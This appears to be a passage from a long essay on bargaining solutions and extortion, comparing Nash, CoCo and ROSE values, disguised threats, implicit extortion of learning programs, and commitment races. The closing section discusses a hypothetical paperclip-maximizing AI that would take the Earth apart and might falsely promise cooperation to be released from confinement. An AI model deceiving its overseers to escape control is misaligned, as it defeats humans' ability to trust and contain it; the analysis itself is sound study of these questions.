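The players' preferences don't determine a fair division by themselves. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* acknowledges that we can multiply all of one agent's utilities by ten without changing anything that agent would choose, so "equal utility" has no fixed meaning. Formal bargaining solutions do select a division, but only with further assumptions about what makes a division good. Yudkowsky has said that he and his colleagues haven't published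 a paper on the nature of extortion, partly because so many of the problems are unsolved.

His supporters could decide that the last row is enough. They would say that neither responder is making a threat, and that a proposer who meets the greedy one should bargain hard. That is a reasonable use of "threat", but Yudkowsky's rule requires the proposer to give in with a probability just under 5/9, where 5 is the proposer's idea of a fair share.

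## How bargaining solutions reward or ignore threats

Under Yudkowsky's rule, each player needs their own idea of a fair share. Bargaining theorists have tried to calculate the shares from the game itself, so that people who disagree about fairness could still use the same formula. Most of their formulas start from the disagreement point and divide what the parties gain from a deal. A party that can make disagreement worse for the other side may therefore get a better deal without ever causing that harm.

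### Choosing how to disagree

John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, they get t₁ and t₂. Nash's solution is the outcome that makes

(u₁ − t₁)(u₂ − t₂)

as large as possible without leaving either person worse off than under disagreement. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every such product by ten, so the same outcome still wins. The solution therefore doesn't need a common unit of utility.

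*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who can each work at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
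| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and get 300 and 100. If they can't pay each other, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for the beach each day, which gives them 420 and 140 on average.

They can do better if utility is transferable, meaning that they can pay each other in a unit both value equally. Vendor 1 then takes the beach every day, and together they make 680 instead of 400. Nash's solution splits the extra 280 evenly. Vendor 1 pays 160 to Vendor 2 for staying at the airport, so Vendor 1 ends up with 440 and Vendor 2 with 240.

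Here the disagreement point is what the vendors would do anyway. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can choose the disagreement point. Each party first commits to a strategy that it will follow if they don't agree. Game theorists call this strategy a threat, even if it is something harmless, such as selling hot dogs at the beach. The two strategies determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there.

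With transferable utility, we can work out which threats they should choose. If M is the largest total the parties can reach, the first party gets

t₁ + (M − t₁ − t₂)/2 = M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs t₁ and t₂ matters. A party gains 1 by lowering the other side's disagreement payoff by 2, the same as it would by raising its own by 2. A threat that would lower the threatener's payoff by *c* and the target's by *h* if carried out increases the threatener's share by (*h* − *c*)/2, so it helps only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. By this formula, Schelling's diner, who threatens to blow out his brains over someone's new suit, would weaken his own position. However, he commits before the other person can respond, while Nash's parties both commit and then bargain over the result.

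Nash's parties also have to carry out their threats if the talks fail, even if they would then prefer not to. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai call their own solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. The two parties get

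M/2 + V/2 and M/2 − V/2

To find V, we replace the real game with a zero-sum game in which the first party tries to maximize u₁ − u₂ and the second tries to minimize it. V is the difference the first party can guarantee. For the vendors, V is 200, because going to the beach is also the best strategy in the zero-sum game. The formula gives the first vendor 340 + 100 = 440 and the second 340 − 100 = 240, the same as before.

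In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai show that when two players have complete information and can make side payments, the main solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, all agree with CoCo. An objection to how CoCo treats threats in such games therefore applies to all of them.

Suppose two parties have 5 each, and one of them acquires a button that would destroy 20 of the other's utility. Pressing it doesn't change the holder's own utility. The largest total is still 10. In the zero-sum game, the holder presses the button and gets 5 while the target gets −15, so V is 20. CoCo gives the holder 15 and the target −5. The target pays the holder 10 not to press the button, and would have paid nothing if the button didn't exist.

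Now suppose a factory can save 10 by dumping its waste into a river, but this would cost a fishery downstream 100. If the river stays clean, both get 0, which is the best total because dumping would lower it to −90. But dumping gives the factory an advantage of 110 in the zero-sum game, so CoCo gives the factory 55 and the fishery −55.

Pressing the button would be purposeful harm, since its holder has no reason to press it except to get money from the target. Dumping in the river would be incidental harm, because the factory would save 10 by dumping whether or not the fishery minded. In both cases, CoCo gives the actor half of what the actor would gain from the act plus half of what the other party would lose, which is 0 + 10 for the button holder and 5 + 50 for the factory.

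A price of 55 for clean water looks reasonable as a trade. The factory would accept anything above 10 and the fishery would pay anything below 100, so 55 is halfway. For the button, the same halfway rule gives a price between 0 and 20, although most people would say the right price is 0.

In the earlier road cases, the owner pays under CoCo whether the builder's demand is a threat or a trade. When the road is a threat, the owner pays 20 for the detour. When the builder would have crossed the land anyway, the owner pays 30, and each of them gains 20. The price is lower for the threat only because the builder would lose 10 by carrying it out, whereas in the trade the builder loses 10 by giving up the crossing.

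In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the LessWrong writer Diffractor calculates that under CoCo, a player who acquires an option they don't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500. Diffractor points out that if everyone agreed to divide gains this way, they would all have reason to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, even though they wouldn't need to use them.

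The CoCo value may be useful for measuring how strong a position is. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman describe a related value for any number of players as an evaluation of what each player's position is worth, including their ability to make threats. A person with a button that destroys 20 of your utility may well be in a stronger position than a person without one, but that doesn't mean you should adopt a policy of paying them.

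### Should more options always help?

Kalai and Kalai prove that CoCo is the only solution for these games that satisfies five conditions. The players must reach the largest total payoff. A player who does better than the other in every outcome must receive more. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's share. Adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones must not change either share. Giving a player an extra option must never reduce that player's share.

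Diffractor thinks we must drop the condition that extra options never hurt the player who has them. In a game of chicken, a driver whose car has never had a steering wheel can count on the other driver to swerve. If someone fits a wheel, the other driver can reasonably ask that they take turns swerving, and the first driver's share falls. Kalai and Kalai defend the condition from an arbitrator's point of view. They argue that extra options can increase the players' total payoff, so it is natural to reward players for revealing them, or at least not to punish them.

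The button example shows how the condition leads to paying threateners. Suppose the button is stuck down, so the target will lose 20 and end up with −15 unless it pulls a lever that gives the holder 15 and the target −5. The target pulls the lever because −5 is better than −15. Now suppose somebody repairs the button, so the holder can choose not to press it. If extra options can never hurt the holder, it must still get at least 15. The lever only does what a payment of 10 could do, so removing it shouldn't change the outcome, and the target ends up making the CoCo payment. But as Diffractor argues, being willing to pay someone who can't avoid harming you doesn't mean you should pay someone who can.

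Diffractor's initial alternative was to restrict what counts as a disagreement point. The fallback strategies must form an equilibrium, so that each party is doing the best it can for itself if the talks really do fail. The parties then split any gain from agreement evenly. (Diffractor preferred correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate using a shared source of randomness, but this makes no difference to the examples here.)

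This agrees with the utility test on the factory and the roads. The factory would dump its waste if the talks failed, so the fishery still pays 55. The owner pays 30 to the builder who is selling a detour, but nothing to the builder who is using the road as a threat, because the second builder would take the detour anyway.

The button is a more awkward case because its holder is indifferent between pressing it and not pressing it, so both are equilibria. The target pays nothing if the parties' fallback is an unpressed button, and 10 if it is a pressed one. A preference of just 0.01 would break the tie. The target pays nothing if pressing would cost the holder that much, but slightly more than 10 if the holder would enjoy it by that much. A threatener could therefore earn 10 by learning to take even this slight pleasure in the target's suffering.

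A commenter under the post described the problem more generally, saying that agents have an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain if equilibria set the disagreement point. The commenter didn't think this was a strong objection, because the scheme probably doesn't reward honest reporting of preferences anyway.

The commenter objected mainly to the proposal's reason for dismissing a threat, which was that the threatener wouldn't want to carry it out once the talks had failed. Under functional decision theory, an agent evaluates whole policies, and one choosing its policy in advance may have good reason to include going straight in a game of chicken. The commenter concluded that the hostile strategies behind CoCo weren't absurd after all.

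The commenter also suggested using what actually happens when talks break down. People would then be more willing to use the formula, because agreement would be better than the real alternative. But if the parties always agree, they never find out what would have happened otherwise, which is a version of the default problem. To solve this, the commenter suggested assuming that talks sometimes fail and learning from the failures.

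### The ROSE value

A later post in Diffractor's sequence proposes the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It averages the results of two versions of the negotiation, with a different party having the initiative in each.

The party with the initiative commits to a strategy. Left alone, the other party would choose the reply that was best for itself. The party with the initiative offers it just enough money to choose the reply with the largest total instead, and keeps the rest. The most that the first party can extract in this way is

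S₁ = the maximum over its strategies of (the largest total the other party could then produce − the most the other party could then get for itself)

The other party can then make a counteroffer. It promises the first party S₁ in return for cooperating on the outcome with the largest total of all, M, and keeps M − S₁. If S₂ is what the second party could extract when it has the initiative, the first party averages S₁ and M − S₂. The ROSE values are therefore

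M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2 and M/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/2

Suppose Vendor 1 has the initiative and commits to the beach. The largest total is then 680, with Vendor 2 at the airport. Vendor 2 would get 100 by going to the beach too, so Vendor 1 keeps the remaining 580. If Vendor 2 has the initiative and commits to the beach, the largest total is 440, with Vendor 1 at the airport. Vendor 1 could get 300 by competing at the beach, so Vendor 2 can extract 140. The ROSE values are 560 for Vendor 1 and 120 for Vendor 2.

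Vendor 2 gets 240 under CoCo. CoCo has Vendor 1 pay 160 to avoid the competition, while ROSE has Vendor 1 pay 40. The difference is large because Vendor 2 gains only 20 by going to the beach while Vendor 1 loses 300, much as in the case of the factory and the fishery.

The button has no effect under ROSE. If its holder has the initiative and doesn't press it, the largest total is 10 and the target could get 5 for itself, so the holder extracts 5. If the holder presses it, the total is −10 and the target gets −15, so the holder still extracts 5. The 20 points of damage cancel out because they reduce both the total and the target's payoff. When the target has the initiative, it also extracts 5 (10 − 5). The parties therefore get 5 each, as they did before the button existed.

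In the factory example, M is 0. If the factory has the initiative and dumps its waste, the total is −90 and the fishery gets −100, so the factory extracts 10. If the fishery has the initiative, the largest total is 0 and the factory could get 10, so the fishery extracts −10. The formula gives the factory (10 + 10)/2, which is 10, and the fishery −10, so the fishery pays the factory what it gives up by keeping the river clean.

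Diffractor proves more generally that the ROSE values don't change when every player gets buttons that destroy any other player's utility, up to any finite limit. Pressing a button must not lower the player's own utility, and players must be able to combine it with any other move. Diffractor calls this property threat resistance rather than immunity because it covers only this kind of threat.

In games where only one party has a real choice, ROSE is the only solution that resists threats and meets a few other conditions. The parties must reach the largest total, each must get at least what it could guarantee for itself, and duplicate options must change nothing. For these games, Diffractor also keeps Kalai and Kalai's condition that extra options never hurt the party with the choice.

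We can illustrate the proof by supposing that the factory can choose only between clean water, worth 0 to both parties, and an outcome worth 10 to the factory and −10 to the fishery. The factory can guarantee itself 10, the fishery can't get less than −10, and the largest total is 0, so the solution has to be 10 and −10. Threat resistance means that the solution stays the same if we give the factory free destruction buttons. The factory could then reproduce the effect of dumping its waste by choosing the second outcome and destroying another 90 of the fishery's utility, so adding the real option to dump doesn't change the solution either.

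Finally, we take away the buttons and the invented outcome. The factory has lost options, so it can't get more than 10. But it can still guarantee itself 10 by dumping, so it must get exactly 10, and the fishery must get −10 because the total is 0. This is the original game, and we have reached it without assuming what a fair price for clean water would be.

This table gives the payment by the party that wants to avoid the harm:

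| Case | CoCo | Equilibrium fallback with an even split | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free button that destroys 20 | 10 | 0 or 10 | 0 |
| The same button, if pressing it gives the holder 0.01 of pleasure | About 10 | About 10 | 0.01 |
| Factory that saves 10 by costing the fishery 100 | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| Road as a threat | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour for sale | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Vendor 2 stays away from the beach | 160 | 160 | 40 |

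ROSE avoids the jump that let an actor profit so much from a penny's worth of spite. Diffractor wanted small changes in preferences to have only small effects on the result. This rules out starting from the actor's favourite option and splitting the gain evenly, because a small change in preferences can switch the favourite from a harmless option to a very harmful one.

Under ROSE, a spiteful person can still gain from spite, but only as much as hurting the target is worth to him. The sadist from earlier, who would gain a net 20 by hurting the target, would receive 20 for leaving the target alone. Someone who had deliberately become a sadist would also receive 20, but only if hurting the target had really become worth 20 to him.

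### How does the baker make a living?

The low prices in the last column are less attractive when the actor is selling something useful. A commenter under the ROSE post imagined a baker, Bob, who has made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice pays him a penny, and the commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

Suppose the loaf is worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Bob. His best payoff without a payment is 0, whatever he does, so ROSE gives him 0 and leaves the whole 3 to Alice, apart from a penny to persuade him. CoCo gives him 1.50, because in the zero-sum game he bins the bread, and Alice pays him not to bin it.

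Binning the bread has the same structure as pressing the button. The actor loses nothing by either act, and the other person ends up worse off than if the actor had chosen differently. Most people would say that Bob is offering Alice a benefit and the button holder is threatening a loss, but that distinction depends on a baseline, which neither the CoCo nor the ROSE formula contains. Bob and the button holder both receive a payment under CoCo, and neither does under ROSE.

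The commenter suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. The ingredients cost him $1, so if she knows she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If the chance that she will want it is only even, she can pay $1.01 regardless, or $2.02 only if she wants it. Bob then covers his costs on average, but his average profit is still only a penny.

Starting the game before Bob bakes also helps separate him from the extortionist. Suppose building the destruction button reduces its maker's payoff by 1. If the game starts before the button is built, the largest total payoff comes from not building it, and ROSE gives the maker 5. A maker who builds it anyway doesn't recover the 1, whereas Bob recovers his $1 because the outcome with the largest total payoff includes his bread. In the version that started later, both had already taken these losses before the game began.

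Kalai and Kalai's example of a sacrifice is similar to Bob's baking. The first player can do nothing, which gives both players 0, or give up 1 so that the second player gains 3. Under CoCo, the second player pays 2 to the first, so each ends up with 1. Under ROSE, the second player pays only 1, which reimburses the first player and leaves the second with the entire gain of 2. An arbitrator who wanted people to look for such opportunities might prefer CoCo.

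Another commenter defended ROSE's payment to people like the factory owner. If I find an action that makes me $10 better off, the commenter argued, I should gain $10, and it is reasonable for you to pay me not to take it. On this view, the payment compensates the actor for giving up a real gain, so it isn't a failure to resist threats.

Under ROSE, the factory gets 10 whether it dumps its waste or accepts the fishery's money, so it has no reason to look for a more damaging way to save the same 10, or to move upstream from a more valuable fishery. Under CoCo, it would have reason to do both, because a factory that could save 10 by causing 1,000 of damage would receive 505.

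However, it isn't obvious that the fishery should pay for something it may have had a right to all along. Someone who could gain $10 by stealing your bicycle and selling it also gives up a real gain by leaving it in your garage. Under ROSE, you would pay the thief, as you would under a policy based only on whether the thief will go ahead. We would need a moral baseline to say that you owe the thief nothing.

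### Conditional threats and conditional bonuses

The destruction buttons in Diffractor's theorem do the same damage whatever the target does, but threateners usually want damage that depends on the target's reply. Diffractor describes a new move that ruins every reply the target might make except those that benefit the threatener. This reduces what the target could get by pursuing its own interests without reducing the largest total, so the damage no longer cancels out.

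We can see the problem by giving the button holder a policy of pressing the button unless the target pays 20. For comparison, suppose a baker has a loaf worth 20 to a customer and nothing to the baker, and will either give it away or hand it over only for a payment of 20. The payoffs are:

| | Other person pays 20 | Other person doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Holder never presses the button | holder 25, target −15 | holder 5, target 5 |
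| Holder presses the button unless paid | holder 25, target −15 | holder 5, target −15 |
| Baker gives the loaf away | baker 20, customer 0 | baker 0, customer 20 |
| Baker gives the loaf only if paid | baker 20, customer 0 | baker 0, customer 0 |

If the holder has the initiative and uses the conditional threat, the target gets −15 whether it pays or not. The largest total is still 10, because the target can pay and avoid the damage, so the holder extracts 10 − (−15) = 25. When the target has the initiative, it refuses to pay and extracts 5. ROSE therefore gives the holder 15 and the target −5, the same as CoCo gave when the button was unconditional. Being able to attach a condition to the button raises its value to the holder under ROSE from 0 to 10.

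Making the button more destructive doesn't increase this payment if the demand stays at 20. At 200 points of damage, the target would still pay rather than refuse, and the ROSE values would still be 15 and −5. This agrees with Diffractor's observation that conditional threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets from them, not how much they hurt the target. But a holder with a more destructive button can demand more if the target can afford it, and a demand for 200 would bring in 100.

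The baker's sale also brings in 10. If we subtract 5 from each of the extortionist's payoffs and add 15 to each of the target's, we get the payoffs of the baker and the customer. These constants make no difference to CoCo or ROSE, so neither can give the baker 10 for the bread without giving the extortionist 10 for the button. The mayor and the buyer had the same problem when they compared only paying and refusing.

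A reader who reviewed the post pointed out that ROSE resists unconditional threats, but that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional bonuses, such as a promise to pay someone who chooses a particular action. Removing every advantage from conditional commitments would also remove the baker's income. In ordinary bargaining, where a sale requires both parties to agree, ROSE still sets a price of $9 for an object worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer.

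The commenter who defended paying for a forgone gain also worried about removing too many threats. Suppose you can break into someone's house and steal their gold, but they can defend it, which would make the burglary much worse for you. The owner's defence is a conditional threat, but the commenter didn't think it would be reasonable for you to resist it and try to steal the gold anyway. If you could use the gold more productively than its owner, then under ROSE the owner gives it to you and you pay them what they could have made from it.

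ROSE does provide some protection against threats when the possible agreements limit how much anyone can demand. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units and can't make any other payments. If disagreement leaves both at 0, Nash's solution gives them 5 each. If disagreement would instead leave the second person at −90, Nash's solution gives all 10 units to the first, because the second gains so much from any agreement. The ROSE solution stays at 5 each, because it lies halfway between the agreements that give each person the most, and that maximum is still 10 for both.

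As Diffractor puts it, if you have settled on an acceptable deal and then learn that sharks will eat you unless you agree, you shouldn't change anything. The exception is when the old disagreement point was limiting what the other side could ask. A seller with a rival buyer offering 7 can refuse any price below 7, so losing that rival weakens the seller's position even under ROSE.

Diffractor presented ROSE as a large improvement on CoCo but was unsure whether it was the right solution, and had not derived it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. In a later comment, Diffractor reported a contender that seemed to resist threats much more strongly, then added that it was still vulnerable to conditional threats. Diffractor then found another candidate that felt less contrived and provably avoided this vulnerability, but said it still needed a lot of work.

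### Can a formula resist threats without defining them?

The ROSE formula doesn't refer to an actor's purpose, and we can calculate it without deciding whether any harm is a threat. But Diffractor had to specify which acts should have no effect. The proof depends on defining one kind of threat as destruction that a player can add to any other move without losing anything.

In games where only the actor has a choice, ROSE also uses the response test's comparison. The actor gets what its best act would be worth to it if the other party could not respond. The button holder gets nothing extra because pressing the button is worthless without a payment, and the factory gets 10 because dumping its waste is worth 10 anyway. The sadist gets 20 for the same reason, even though the utility test classifies his harm as purposeful.

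The legal scholar Elhauge similarly distinguishes contrived threats from uncontrived warnings. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened if threats had been impossible. Elhauge argues that only contrived threats are unlawfully coercive, and that an agreement produced by a warning can only benefit the parties to it. The agreement may still be unlawful because it harms somebody else, as some blackmail agreements do. By this standard, the fishery's payment to the factory isn't coerced, whether the price is 10 or 55. The distinction is enough to determine whether the fishery has received a threat, but ROSE and CoCo must also set the amount it pays.

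For conditional demands, no formula can distinguish the extortionist from the baker unless the payoffs include more information. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion and bargaining have the same basic payoff structure but differ in the reputation that paying creates. If we include this effect in the payoffs, giving in to a demand for $10,000 may be much worse than losing $10,000.

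Suppose paying the button holder attracts another extortionist, who takes 10 from the target, while buying the loaf attracts another baker, whose bread leaves the customer 10 better off. The target now gets −25 by paying and −15 by refusing the conditional demand. The customer gets 10 by paying and 0 by refusing. Adding a constant to the payoffs can no longer turn one game into the other. But to find this difference, we had to predict how others would treat someone known to pay, as the expectation test does, before applying a bargaining formula.

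## Refusing extortion when threats can be disguised

If a target is known to refuse threats and accept trades, every threatener has a reason to disguise threats as trades. How much this matters depends on how much the target loses by mistaking one for the other.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button, so she profits on average from making the threat when the chance of payment is above one in three.

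Suppose Carol has a similar button, except that pressing it earns her 500. She will press it whatever Bob is known for, and she offers not to for 1,000. Bob's losses depend on his reputation:

| | Alice, who would press only to get money from Bob | Carol, who would press anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is known to pay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob is known to refuse | 0 | 10,000 |

If Bob mistakes Alice for a trader, he loses 1,000 that a reputation for refusing would have saved. If he mistakes Carol for a threatener, he loses 10,000 instead of 1,000, so he is 9,000 worse off.

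If Bob can't tell people like Carol from people like Alice, his best policy depends on how common each kind is, as it did with the two art thieves. He should pay everyone if at least one in ten of the people who would approach a known payer are like Carol, and otherwise refuse everyone. Disguised threats therefore hurt honest sellers as well as targets, because if Bob refuses, the Alices earn nothing and Carol destroys $10,000 that she would have spared for $1,000.

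### Passing for a trader

Alice could try to become someone who enjoys Bob's ruin. If the pleasure were worth 600 to her, pressing the button would leave her 100 ahead even if Bob never paid. As with the house buyer's bet, the response test identifies the threat only if we apply it to her whole history. Bob therefore has to know that the taste is new and why she acquired it.

Nate Soares considers agents who insist that their harmful habits come from their evolutionary past and aren't a strategy. He doubts that giving in even to the sincere ones would be wise, because others would damage their own minds and hide the traces if doing so let them collect the same payments.

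If Alice has really changed, she will press the button when Bob refuses, so recognizing the disguised threat doesn't save his money. Refusing protects him only if Alice is still considering the change and expects him to find out about it.

A builder can disguise a threat by investing in advance. In the earlier example of a threat, building the road through the owner's land costs 120 and going around costs 110. Suppose the builder first spends 25 on an access track that lowers the cost of the land route to 100, then shows the owner the new figures and asks for 30 to go around. These figures are the same as those of the builder who was honestly selling a detour.

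If the owner pays, the builder has spent 105, which is 5 better than quietly going around. If the owner refuses, the builder has spent 125, which is 15 worse. The scheme is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above three in four, while the undisguised threat needed only one in four. The owner can therefore make the investment a bad one by catching slightly more than a quarter of the disguises and refusing those builders.

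To do this, the owner needs accounts that show when the builder made the track, and some idea of what else it was for. A builder with an honest reason can show these accounts, and the owner can count a refusal against the builder. If the track will also serve next year's road, the builder's purpose remains ambiguous.

### Punishment without a demand

Alice and the builder both make a demand, so the target knows there is something to examine. In *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano describes a manipulator who doesn't need to make one. The manipulator does something destructive whenever the target fails to act as the manipulator wants, and the target gradually learns to avoid the harm.

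In Christiano's most blatant case, someone asks for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would immediately recognise this as extortion. A manipulator who runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product is much harder to recognise. The company may notice only that changes make people unhappy, and decide to make fewer of them.

Christiano is mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring a high reward. Such a program also occasionally tries something different. Suppose it has learned to pay the $100 but still refuses one time in ten, and that the manipulator responds to each refusal by spending $500 to cause it $150 of harm. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, making a profit of $400. The program keeps paying because it has learned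 that refusing costs $150 and paying costs $100. It would have to refuse one time in six for the manipulator to break even.

Training the program to pay through punishment alone could be expensive, because at first it would hardly ever pay. Christiano suggests that the manipulator begin with rewards, sending back $20 for every $10 it receives. The manipulator can then shrink the reward and increase the punishment, because the program doesn't distinguish a bonus for paying from a penalty for not paying.

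This policy is a threat under both the utility test and the response test, because the manipulator wouldn't attack a target that didn't mind the attacks or couldn't learn from them. Neither test requires a spoken demand. But the target sees only a pattern in its own results, so it can't apply either test unless it suspects that somebody is causing the pattern.

For this reason, Christiano argues, even an agent whose decision theory requires it to refuse extortion is safe only when it recognises the extortion. A simple learning program can't discover the mistake by experience either, because the harm from being known to give in comes long after the agent gives in. He doesn't expect a general remedy, because much of what we know about the world consists of patterns we can't explain, and an agent that ignored them all would be at a serious disadvantage. People are vulnerable too. He imagines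 a social network that subtly punishes users who don't visit often enough.

One commenter objected that Christiano's description fits almost any kind of learning if we replace loaded words such as "manipulator" and "destructive". That is true of what the target observes, but not of the manipulator, who stops punishing as soon as it no longer works.

### Boulders

A threatener can also disguise itself by becoming something that can't respond to the target at all. Mikhail Samin, who worked out a version of Yudkowsky's rule for threats, recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. A LessWrong user objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will certainly swerve. But if agents who refuse threats still give way to things that can't respond to them, other agents have a reason to appear unable to respond.

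Samin replied that a natural boulder is on the road because of physics, and would be there whatever drivers did. If somebody rolled it there because drivers swerve, it is a threat. Another participant said the relevant agent is whoever sent the boulder. Applying the response test to the sender gives the right answer, much as it did for the employer who hired a sadist.

The sender of a disguised threat is often easy to find, because somebody has to collect the payment. For example, when a company gives its customer service staff no authority to grant refunds, an angry customer can see that the inflexibility benefits the company. An agent that wanted only to make the target suffer a loss, set a boulder rolling, and then permanently disabled itself would be harder to trace, because nobody would come to collect. To catch that agent, the target would need to know where every boulder came from.

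### The mayor and the crime boss

Identifying a threat doesn't determine who gives way. In the LessWrong discussion about the mayor with dark secrets, a crime boss responds to the mayor's hypnosis by visiting a hypnotist too. On election evening, he sends the mayor a video of himself being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can't give in.

A commenter tried to clear up the puzzle by replacing the two people with programs. The boss's program outputs 1 to blackmail and 0 to leave the mayor alone. The mayor's program outputs 1 to give in and 0 to refuse. Each program can have a fixed output, or it can read the other program and respond to it. With the payoffs from the mayor's original table, the combinations are:

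| | Mayor always refuses | Mayor gives in to a boss who can't be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Boss always threatens | mayor −100, boss −1 | mayor −10, boss 20 |
| Boss threatens only if the mayor would pay | mayor 0, boss 0 | No result |

Each does best when it is fixed and the other responds. The last cell has no result because each program begins by running the other, so neither finishes.

The commenter concluded that the two commitments are logically symmetric. The ones and zeros could stand for anything, so nothing in the logic makes "I will never give in" stronger than "I will threaten you anyway". A proof that the mayor can always win by making such a commitment would also work for the boss. The commenter guessed that two very capable agents would notice this and look for a compromise, but couldn't say what it would be when only one of them can blackmail the other.

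This argument is right about the programs, but the payoffs aren't symmetric. If both are fixed, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, so the boss has much less reason to worry about a collision. The number of people on each side also matters, because by the earlier arithmetic, a boss who threatens every mayor still profits unless more than about 95 percent of them refuse.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion said that commitments influence only those who respond to them, so the contest becomes one between factions. Mayors could agree to refuse together and to punish anyone who threatens one of them. Baumann likewise thinks that threats are pointless in a population that never gives in and is quick to punish. But bosses can organise as well. A critic of Samin's rule said that cooperation among targets might break the symmetry, but that other things might break it the other way.

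Refusing extortion can also fail because of the order in which the parties commit. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on other people's commitments. Their example uses the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter that calls for retaliation should deter an attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister now has a reason to forbid retaliation, which leaves Britain defenceless. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

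The same thing can happen with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically once deployed. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and so lose a deposit. In the other, the outcome is the same whoever commits first.

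Being able to see how the other side reasons may not help. Baumann mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse predictor's commitments and has to respond to them. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the related point that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

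### Giving in 97 percent of the time

Samin's rule is meant to make such collisions rare. As with unfair offers, the target sometimes gives in, but rarely enough that the threatener would have done better by being fair.

His example is a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash is worth −100. Samin takes 2 each as the fair result, which the drivers can reach by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. (The one who swerves must therefore get −1.) Suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability *p*, that driver expects

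5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100

This is below 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. At 97 percent, the other driver expects 1.85 and would have done better with the coin. You expect −3.97, compared with −1 if you always swerved and −100 if you never did.

The critic objects that the other driver can reason in the same way. Your rule discourages the other driver from committing to go straight only if they treat your rule as fixed. But they may have committed in the hope that you would treat their commitment as fixed and drop your 3 percent chance of going straight. Neither of you has a better claim to hold firm while the other adjusts. The rule does make crashes less frequent when neither of you backs down, from every game to about one in 33.

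It gives Bob less protection, because a failed threat costs Alice little. To make her threat unprofitable, he has to keep his probability of paying below one in three. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average. Baumann also considers giving Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in retaliation, a failed threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (more than he owns, so this assumes he can go into debt). He can then pay with a probability of up to five in seven, which reduces his average loss to about $3,900 if Alice still threatens him.

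The rule also gives extorters new reasons to disguise their threats. If a failed threat costs Alice $50, Bob should pay less than one time in 21. But if pressing the button earns her even $1, she isn't making a threat, and Bob should pay every time. A $51 change in what she gains by pressing raises her income from almost nothing to the full $1,000.

A threatener can also profit by exaggerating the cost of carrying out the threat. If Bob believes that pressing the button would cost Alice 5,000, he will think he can safely pay almost five times in six. If the real cost is 500, Alice then makes about 750 on average. She therefore benefits if pressing the button looks either profitable or very costly to her. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in, which defeats both tricks but leaves Bob with no protection against Carol.

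### When the stronger party doesn't care

Carol presses the button because it earns her money, so a reputation for refusing threats won't stop her. Soares makes the same point about a far more powerful agent, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Some people hope that such an AI would leave humanity a few stars because it followed a decision theory like the one he developed with Yudkowsky. Soares thinks they have misunderstood the theory, because an agent that follows it cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants.

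The machine would take the Earth apart because the matter is useful, so the harm is incidental, like the harm from the highway through an inhabited planet. The machine hasn't made a demand that people could refuse.

Suppose they have locked the machine up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. This is a real trade only if their decision depends on whether this particular machine will keep its promise. If they release it because they guess that there is an even chance it is honest, they would also have released a dishonest machine that looked the same to them, and that machine would end up with twice as many paperclips. Soares suspects that anyone who understood the machine well enough to tell the difference could have built a friendly one.

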